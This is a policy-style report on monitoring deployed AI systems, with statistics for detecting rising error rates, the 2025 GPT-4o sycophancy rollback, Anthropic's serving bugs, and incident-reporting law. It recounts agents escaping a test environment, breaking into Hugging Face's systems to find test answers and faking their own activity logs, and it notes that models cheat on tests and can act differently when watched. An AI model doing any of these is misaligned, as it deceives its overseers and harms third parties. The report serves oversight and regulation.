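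The most capable general-purpose models come under the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers post-market monitoring in Measure 3.5. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* lists this monitoring as one of five elements of risk analysis. The others are general information about the risk, tests of the model, modelling of how harm could occur, and estimates of its likelihood and severity. Findings from after release feed back into that analysis, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* states that a provider must take corrective action immediately if it concludes that a risk is unacceptable.

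### How many cases it takes to detect a change

Suppose pharmacists at the pharmacy chain check a random sample of the chatbot's answers and find errors in 5 per cent. The chain wants to know if the rate later rises to 7 per cent, which at 100,000 answers a month would mean 2,000 more wrong ones. It needs labelled answers, meaning answers that a person has marked right or wrong. The number needed in each period is about

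n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of comparisons in which nothing has changed, counting apparent rises and falls. The 0.84 gives the chain an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size, which statisticians call the power of the test. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07,

n = 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200.

If the pharmacists label 400 answers a week, they need five and a half weeks of answers from before the change and the same from after it. A chain that labelled only 500 answers in each period would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the rise, so a finding of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that no rise had occurred. Larger changes need far fewer answers, and the chain could detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent with about 430 per period.

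### Control charts

Few people who run a system want to wait 11 weeks for one comparison. A control chart lets them check every week. It plots each week's error rate against the baseline, with limits at

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a baseline error rate of 5 per cent and 400 answers a week, the limits are 1.7 and 8.3 per cent, so a week with 34 or more errors should be investigated. If the underlying error rate has not changed, this happens in about two weeks in 1,000. The hospital group's limits of 4.2 and 7.4 alarms per 100 patients come from the same formula.

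The wide limits prevent false alarms but make the chart slow to reveal small changes. If the true error rate rose to 7 per cent, the pharmacists would expect 28 errors a week, which is well inside the limits. Each week there would be about a one-in-seven chance of a point falling outside them, so the pharmacists would wait seven weeks on average to see one.

A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. The expected number of errors is 20 at the baseline and 28 after the rise, so the pharmacists subtract the midpoint, 24, from each week's errors and keep a running total that never falls below zero:

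total this week = max(0, total last week + errors − 24).

They investigate when the total reaches 15. An invented run of results shows how it works:

| Week | Errors in 400 answers | Errors minus 24 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 29 | +5 | 7 |
| 4 | 27 | +3 | 10 |
| 5 | 31 | +7 | 17 |

No week came close to 34 errors, but the total passed 15 in the fifth week. On average, this chart would show the rise after four or five weeks.

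Both charts depend on the baseline. If the chatbot was already giving wrong doses when the chain measured it, the fault will look normal. Seasonal changes also cause problems, because winter brings more questions about children's medicines. One of Rao and colleagues' participants asked whether anyone had established any performance baselines, and others wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review.

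### Rare harms and false alarms

Some harms are so rare that even a large sample may contain none. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious harm. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000.

A service with 10 million conversations a month could therefore still have up to 3,000 harmful ones. If the reviewers recognise only half of the harmful conversations they read, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 6,000 a month.

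Providers of large services use software to search all the conversations, but rarity causes a different problem there. Suppose 100 of the 10 million conversations involve someone planning a serious crime. A detector flags 90 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest:

| | Real cases | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 9,989,900 |
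| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A provider that banned every flagged account would punish about 111 innocent users for each real case. Human review at three minutes per flag would take more than 500 hours.

A second automated check could reduce the reviewers' load. If it kept 90 per cent of the real cases and only 1 per cent of the false alarms, reviewers would see 81 real cases among about 180 flags. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flagged crime fiction as real plans, for example, those false alarms would still reach the reviewers.

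OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own AI agents, with four automated layers before the human response. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in an outside test that year, and OpenAI has since said it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that a system aware of being monitored could change its behaviour and so give a misleading picture of its capabilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

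### Late outcomes, and outcomes that a warning prevents

The hospital learns within a day whether a patient has declined, but a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower will repay. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that such outcome labels are often late, expensive or missing.

A system can look better than it is when the outcomes it predicts take time to appear. Suppose a bank made 10,000 loans a year ago, and 500 of the borrowers, or 5 per cent, have defaulted. It then lends to 10,000 new customers, of whom 100 default in the first few months. The overall default rate falls to 600 in 20,000, or 3 per cent, although the software is no better at choosing borrowers. The bank should compare loans of the same age, for example by tracking the share of each month's borrowers who default within 12 months. Until those figures arrive, it can watch for early signs such as a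 missed first payment.

Some of the outcomes needed to check a system's decisions are never observed. A bank, for example, can see which of its loans default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a small random sample of people just below the pass mark. Some of them will default, and the bank has to count those losses as a cost of monitoring.

Slow outcomes also affect how long deployers should keep records. Article 26 requires them to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could not examine them when a loan failed after 12. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

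A good warning creates the opposite problem to a growing loan book, because it can make a useful system look worse. In the invented test of the risk score, staff did not see the scores, and the score caught 240 of 400 declines. Suppose nurses now respond to the alarms and prevent half of the declines that the score correctly predicts:

| | Staff cannot see the scores | Staff prevent half of the flagged declines |
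|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by a decline | 240 of 580 (41%) | 120 of 580 (21%) |
| Declines that the score caught | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 280 (43%) |
| Declines that the score missed | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

The score has not changed, and 120 patients have avoided a decline. But the share of missed declines has passed 50 per cent, the level at which the medical director must suspend the score under the hospital's plan. If the provider retrained the model on these records, the new version might also give lower scores to the patients whom treatment had kept from declining.

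A hospital can't count every treated patient as a correct alarm, because the alarm may have prompted unnecessary treatment. Researchers faced a similar difficulty with the live sepsis alarms at four American health systems. It is better to record how staff responded to each alarm and to compare deaths and transfers to intensive care on similar wards with and without the score. The hospital can also hide the scores for a limited period at a site that is about to start using them, which gives a baseline unaffected by the alarms without withdrawing an alarm already in use.

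### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem.

OpenAI trains such models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

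The company had several chances to notice:

| Signal | What it showed | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results | No test in the release process tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | People seemed to like the new version | OpenAI took this as a reason to launch |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |
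| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Work on related risks was under way | It was not yet part of the release process |

The trial was a weak check because, like the training, it drew on users' immediate approval. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial for the same reason that it was harmful. The expert testers offered the most independent evidence, but OpenAI had no rule for how much unease should delay a launch. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

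Monitoring after release worked better. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish how many people had received harmful answers by then, or how much more sycophantic the model had become.

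*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the numbers looked good, and to announce subtle updates. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be slight.

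A monitoring plan could have included a way to measure what made the testers uneasy. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions several hundred messages in which a user states a false belief or a reckless plan, then counted how often each version endorsed it. The old version's rate would have been the baseline, and a rise above a set limit would have delayed the launch regardless of the trial results. OpenAI would still have needed to anticipate the harm, but its staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

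### Anthropic's three bugs, August and September 2025

Anthropic's problem that summer lay in the software that ran its models. Anthropic identified three separate bugs:

| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed on 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
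| Corrupted output | 25 August | Answers in English occasionally contained Thai or Chinese characters, or code had obvious errors | 2 September |
| Word selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month as complaints became more frequent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day a traffic change made the routing bug worse, but nobody immediately connected the two.

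The share of requests that were misrouted also understated how many people the routing bug affected. It peaked at 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, but about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some customers had repeated trouble while many saw nothing wrong.

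Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because its models often recover from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were too noisy. Some invented error rates show how hard the routing bug would have been to find in an overall average. Suppose 5 per cent of normal answers contain an error, against 25 per cent of answers from the wrong servers:

| Comparison | Error rates | Labelled answers needed in each group |
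|---|---|---|
| All requests, before the bug and with 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.16% | About 300,000 |
| All requests, before the bug and with 16% misrouted | 5% and 8.2% | About 940 |
| Requests on the right and wrong servers | 5% and 25% | About 50 |

The last comparison takes by far the least effort, but engineers have to think of separating the results by server. A plan for a large service should therefore break its main measures down by hardware, region and software version as well as by groups of people.

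The word-selection bug was even harder to trace. In December 2024 engineers had added a temporary fix for a related fault. They removed it in August because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper problem that the fix had been hiding. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

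Customers learned in stages which models were affected. A notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September described two bugs, both already fixed, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. A customer who relied on the first notice would have had no reason to recheck work done with Opus 3.

Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and it added a check for unexpected characters before release. It also asked users to keep reporting problems. Their reports had been its best evidence, whereas at OpenAI users' approval had helped to hide the fault. Flattery is harder for users to notice than code that does not run, because someone who enjoys a flattering answer may not recognise it as a fault.

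### Monitoring and privacy

Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's investigation. The company restricts when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they could not freely examine the failures they were trying to reproduce. The restriction has a good purpose, since people discuss their health, work and relationships with chatbots. Anthropic set out to develop better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

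Aggregate analysis is one way to learn from conversations without having staff read them. Software summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts the topic and size of each group. It leaves out groups so small that someone in them might be identified. The pharmacy chain could learn that 2,000 parents a month ask about children's doses, without anyone seeing what a particular parent wrote.

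The method works best for common problems. If the chain hides groups of fewer than 50 people, a fault that affects 20 parents will not appear. Lowering the limit would reveal more faults but make it easier to identify individuals. Rao and colleagues report that the researchers behind Clio, Anthropic's tool for aggregate analysis, call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Clio also cannot determine what users intend, and patterns in one company's conversations may not hold for another's system.

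A record can still identify someone after names are removed. According to a study of AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, the times and details of activity in an incident report could help an outsider identify the user. If a hospital log shows an alarm at 3.12 a.m. on a ward with one patient, anyone who knows the ward can identify that patient. The hospital could send the provider monthly totals, merge small groups, and keep the individual records itself. Even then, contracts and data protection law may limit what a deployer can share, so it should agree with the provider on which figures to share before the system goes into use.

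Some investigations require the original text of conversations. The provider can start with totals, move to a small sample with personal details removed if a measure crosses its threshold, and open full conversations only if the sample cannot explain the fault. A second person should approve opening full conversations, and the provider should record who read what and why. Users can shorten the process by choosing to submit a conversation with their complaint. The pharmacist who sent screenshots of 50 test conversations about an invented child gave the chain all the information it needed without revealing any patient's details.

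## Classifying and reporting incidents

When monitoring shows that a system has harmed someone, or nearly has, the organisation that runs it must act before it knows the cause. The same seven steps suit a hospital tool and a frontier model:

1. Contain the harm by restricting the system or switching it off.
2. Preserve the records, including the exact version, its settings and its logs.
3. Classify the event by the harm it caused or could have caused.
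4. Notify the people at risk and any authority named in law.
5. Investigate the causes.
6. Publish what other people need to know to protect themselves.
7. Correct the published account as new facts emerge, and date each correction.

Suppose a laboratory changes the units it uses for a blood test. The new results make the hospital's risk score inaccurate, and a patient with a falsely low score dies. The hospital switches the score off on every ward that uses the laboratory and goes back to its older warning chart. Before anyone repairs the data feed, staff save the raw blood results, the score's settings and a log of what the nurses saw. The hospital tells the provider the same day, because other hospitals may use the same laboratory. It can say in its first notice that nobody knows yet whether the score contributed to the death.

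Repairing an AI system after an incident can conflict with investigating it, because the repair may destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching off a risk score used in patient care, for example, protects patients and leaves the evidence intact.

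### From hazard to serious incident

The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the 2024 wording. It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- injury or damage to people's health;
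- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. On that wording, a near miss is a hazard in which luck or a late catch prevented the harm. A serious incident is one with especially grave results, such as a death. The change of units at the laboratory could produce any of these:

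| Term | What happens at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The score misreads results for an hour, but nobody relies on it in that time |
| Near miss | A patient gets a falsely low score, but a nurse notices the patient's breathing and calls a doctor in time |
| Incident | A patient gets treatment late and spends an extra week in hospital |
| Serious incident | A patient dies |

Other organisations define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near harm, so the nurse's case would qualify. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Like the OECD's definition, it excludes near misses.

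In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria so that people in different countries and industries could describe incidents in the same way. The criteria cover how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and which groups the incident affected. The framework also lists specific causes to choose from, such as human error, deliberate misuse and overreliance.

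The European Commission's template requires less information at first. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it focuses on identifying the product and its version, covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions for a final report. That suits the first days after a death, when the hospital knows which version was running but not why the nurses trusted it. The OECD's fields are more useful once investigators have interviewed the nurses. An organisation could use the Commission's template for its first notice and the OECD's fields for its final report.

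### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The main laws on frontier models and high-risk systems set different deadlines:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
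| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of those models that have signed the code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As under Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
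| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. The EU's deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and California's from when the developer discovers it. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A company in New York therefore cannot wait for its investigation to finish before reporting. The chart also shows that California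 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York allows $3 million for repeat violations.

The American reports can be as short as a paragraph. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, New York's form has four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

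The public has no right to see any of these individual reports. California lets anyone report a critical safety incident through the same confidential state portal that developers use, but nobody can obtain a developer's report through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). State officials share the information with the governor and the legislature, and may redact it first. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive. People outside government therefore depend on what companies choose to publish, what journalists discover and what affected people reveal.

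*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank on the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. An incident in July 2026 tested how much those laws' incident-reporting rules would reveal.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supply most of the timeline:

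| Date | What people noticed or disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed, then rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 11–12 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and extended their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an intrusion by an unknown AI agent system |
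| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |
| By 29 July | Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, and OpenAI a much shorter update |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report; METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own investigation |

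OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the intrusion. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were, so they rebuilt the failed service without recognising that the models were escaping their limits. The rebuild erased the messages from the service. OpenAI later dated the first message to 12 May, so some evidence survived, but copying everything before the rebuild would have been safer.

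OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company also found that its current software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because the company had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation.

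Hugging Face's first notice is a good example of what an organisation can publish before it knows everything. The company reported that someone had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with public models. It said it was still checking whether customers' data was affected and did not know which model was behind the attack. It advised users to replace their access tokens and had already told the police.

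Hugging Face's investigation depended on a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Staff then used a model with published weights on the company's own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face recommends that other organisations choose and check such a model before they need one.

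The later disclosures were uneven. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the amount of detail the two companies gave in late July. Over the following weeks, OpenAI revised its account to report that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and to clarify that some other incidents were separate. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting if the company makes them openly and dates them. That seems right, because an organisation that feared having to correct itself would publish nothing until it was certain.

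METR and Redwood Research supplied independent evidence, but only about part of the incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the warnings in May and the discovery on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack. Readers can therefore check OpenAI's account of what its models did, but largely have to take the company's word for how its staff responded. Its admission that staff had seen warning signs in May is more credible than most such statements, because it reflects badly on the company.

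### The incident under each definition

The same events fit some definitions and not others:

| Definition | Does the incident fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: hazard | Yes, from late May | Models with forbidden internet access could plausibly cause harm |
| OECD: incident | Probably, from the intrusion | Hugging Face had to rebuild systems, which is arguably harm to property |
| OECD: serious incident | Probably not | Nobody died, and the known damage was limited |
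| AI Incident Database: incident | Yes | Near harm is enough |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Doubtful | Only "serious harm to property" or a breach of fundamental-rights law could apply |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, on its wording | The models carried out a cyberattack |
| California and New York: critical safety incident | No, according to California | See below |

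At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the incident was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

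The fourth kind does not require harm. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered each element in July:

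- Deception was uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to establish, because an intrusion with limited costs is a long way from mass injury.

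The August evidence strengthens the case for reporting. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception than taking a forbidden route to an answer does. METR's (2026) summary of the state and EU laws lists autonomous cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 covers, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". None of this proves that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. California's reading was defensible given what the public knew on 10 August, but it is harder to defend now.

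The state's difficulty also shows that the law is partly circular. Officials need to know whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous the model has become before they can decide whether the developer owes them a report. Arnold and Llerena object that the report is supposed to supply that information.

If the law had applied, the state might have learned little more than it did anyway. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, a report to California would have been due on 4 August. If New York's law had been in force, it would have required a report by 23 July, and the Code of Practice would have allowed until 25 July. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, before any of these dates, and its first public account could easily have contained more than the state's form requires. A legal duty would still have mattered, because it would have applied even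 to a company that preferred to keep quiet.

In the EU, the main uncertainty is whether the rules cover this incident. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, but the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. The argument for exclusion is strongest for the internal model that drove most of the attack. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

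California has begun to reconsider its own rules. OpenAI asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require companies to have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lawmakers will still have to decide which incidents below the present threshold a company must report.

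### Why incident counts mislead

The governor's announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The number is worrying, but it does not show whether such escapes are becoming more likely, because companies may have run more tests this year or looked harder for escapes after July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement.

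A count of reports combines three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot becomes more popular and safer, while a newspaper story makes parents more likely to complain:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about doses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harmful answers per 10,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful answers | 500 | 900 |
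| Share that someone reports | 2% | 5% |
| Reports | 10 | 45 |

Reports rise to four and a half times their earlier level. The number of harmful answers rises by 80 per cent, while the share of answers that are harmful falls by 40 per cent. A regulator who saw only the reports would conclude that the chatbot had become much more dangerous, but looking only at the share could mean missing the 400 extra harmful answers.

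Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately. Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. An analyst first writes a precise question in the form "Among these people or systems that do this, how many of these events occur in this period?" The two trends then give one of four results:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
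| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence cannot support a trend, the result is "unclassifiable". The pharmacy chatbot would be "mitigating", although the total harm went up.

The researchers' main worked case counts conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports, had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and articles that combined several stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the apparent rise came from repeated coverage and general articles.

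The database also missed nearly all the conversations that the question covers. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number from published figures on chatbot use and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
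| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Estimated harm rose by two-thirds, while harm per conversation nearly halved. The model that accounts for uncertainty assigned a weight of 58.6 per cent to "mitigating", 31.6 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent to "escalating".

The researchers took their shares of harmful responses from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations and applied them to every major chatbot, so these numbers do not measure how chatbots usually respond. They calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by those shares. The fall from 60 to 33 per cent therefore comes from OpenAI's test results and is weak evidence about other companies' products. The case still shows why a count needs a denominator, and which figures other companies would have to publish to supply a better one.

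News databases are also biased toward sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or scattered harms. The Hugging Face incident received worldwide coverage, but a risk score that misses a few more deteriorating patients at each of 200 hospitals might never appear in the news, even if it hurts far more people.

Even a complete database would need rules for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. An analyst could record the OpenAI case as one incident, one for each model, or one for each of the 700 agents that joined the attack. The start could be the first message in May or the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The European Commission's template has a field for the end date but doesn't define it, so one company might give the day the harm stopped and another the day it repaired the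 system. A regulator that wanted comparable figures would have to settle these questions before collecting the reports.

### How much to report

The late-May warning is a strong argument for a broader reporting threshold. If California had required developers to report unauthorised internet access by a frontier model within 15 days, state officials would have known by about mid-June, a month before the intrusion. Even if officials had not acted on the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the team had seen and decide who should know, which might have brought the warning to the leaders who later missed it.

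Other near misses apparently went unreported too. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, an OpenAI employee told Booth (2026) that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report tying OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. That incident was not disclosed until the autumn. Aviation and other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

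Alex Bores says the version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature originally passed would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Scott Wiener says the same of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. Both lawmakers have an interest in defending their original bills, and nobody can test their claims now.

The argument for a narrow threshold is that serious reports could get lost among many minor ones. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Models often try to cheat on tests, and reporting every attempt would be useless. Staff might also stop looking for problems if each discovery meant more paperwork. Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape the state's risk management for years.

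A law can reduce that burden by requiring less detail about less serious events. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief reports for a wide category of events and more demanding disclosures for a narrow one. They would also allow companies to report less urgent events periodically, and to send a simple notice while they are still containing an emergency. For frontier models, the brief category could cover any unauthorised access to outside systems, any escape from a test environment and any theft of weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Engineers can establish these facts without deciding what a model intended or how likely a catastrophe has become.

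Developers will not notice every incident. A study of generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automatic monitors detected the rest. A state portal that accepts public reports is therefore worth having, although someone harmed by a chatbot may not know the technical details that officials need.

Confidential reporting lets a company describe an unfixed weakness to officials without informing attackers, and the company may be franker if its rivals cannot read the report. But a confidential report helps only if it reaches people who can use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, since federal agencies are better placed to deal with threats to national security. They also note that much of the useful analysis of the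 Hugging Face incident came from outside government, including from employees of competing companies.

Voluntary publication puts companies that reveal incidents at a disadvantage, because they attract more scrutiny than companies that hide them. A short public notice for every reportable incident would remove much of that disadvantage. The notice could give the date, the developer, the kind of system, the harm and whether the problem has been fixed. The regulator could withhold the technical details until they are safe to publish.

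California's anonymised annual report will be less informative. If developers report only one or two incidents in a year, readers may guess which companies were involved but learn almost nothing about what went wrong. If they report none, readers will not be able to tell whether the year was safe or the reporting threshold was too high.

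## Checking from outside whether the duties are met

People outside a company rarely see its incident reports or internal records, so they have to judge it on other evidence. The available methods run roughly from the most distant view of a system to the closest:

| Method | What the checker looks at | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring documents | What a company has published | Whether the statements are true or the product is safe |
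| Comparing promises with conduct | A written commitment and the public evidence about it | What the company did in private |
| Field checks | Employers' job pages, or hospitals' own answers | Who is breaking a rule, if nobody knows whom it covers |
| Matching incidents to duties | Reports of known failures | Failures that stayed out of the news |
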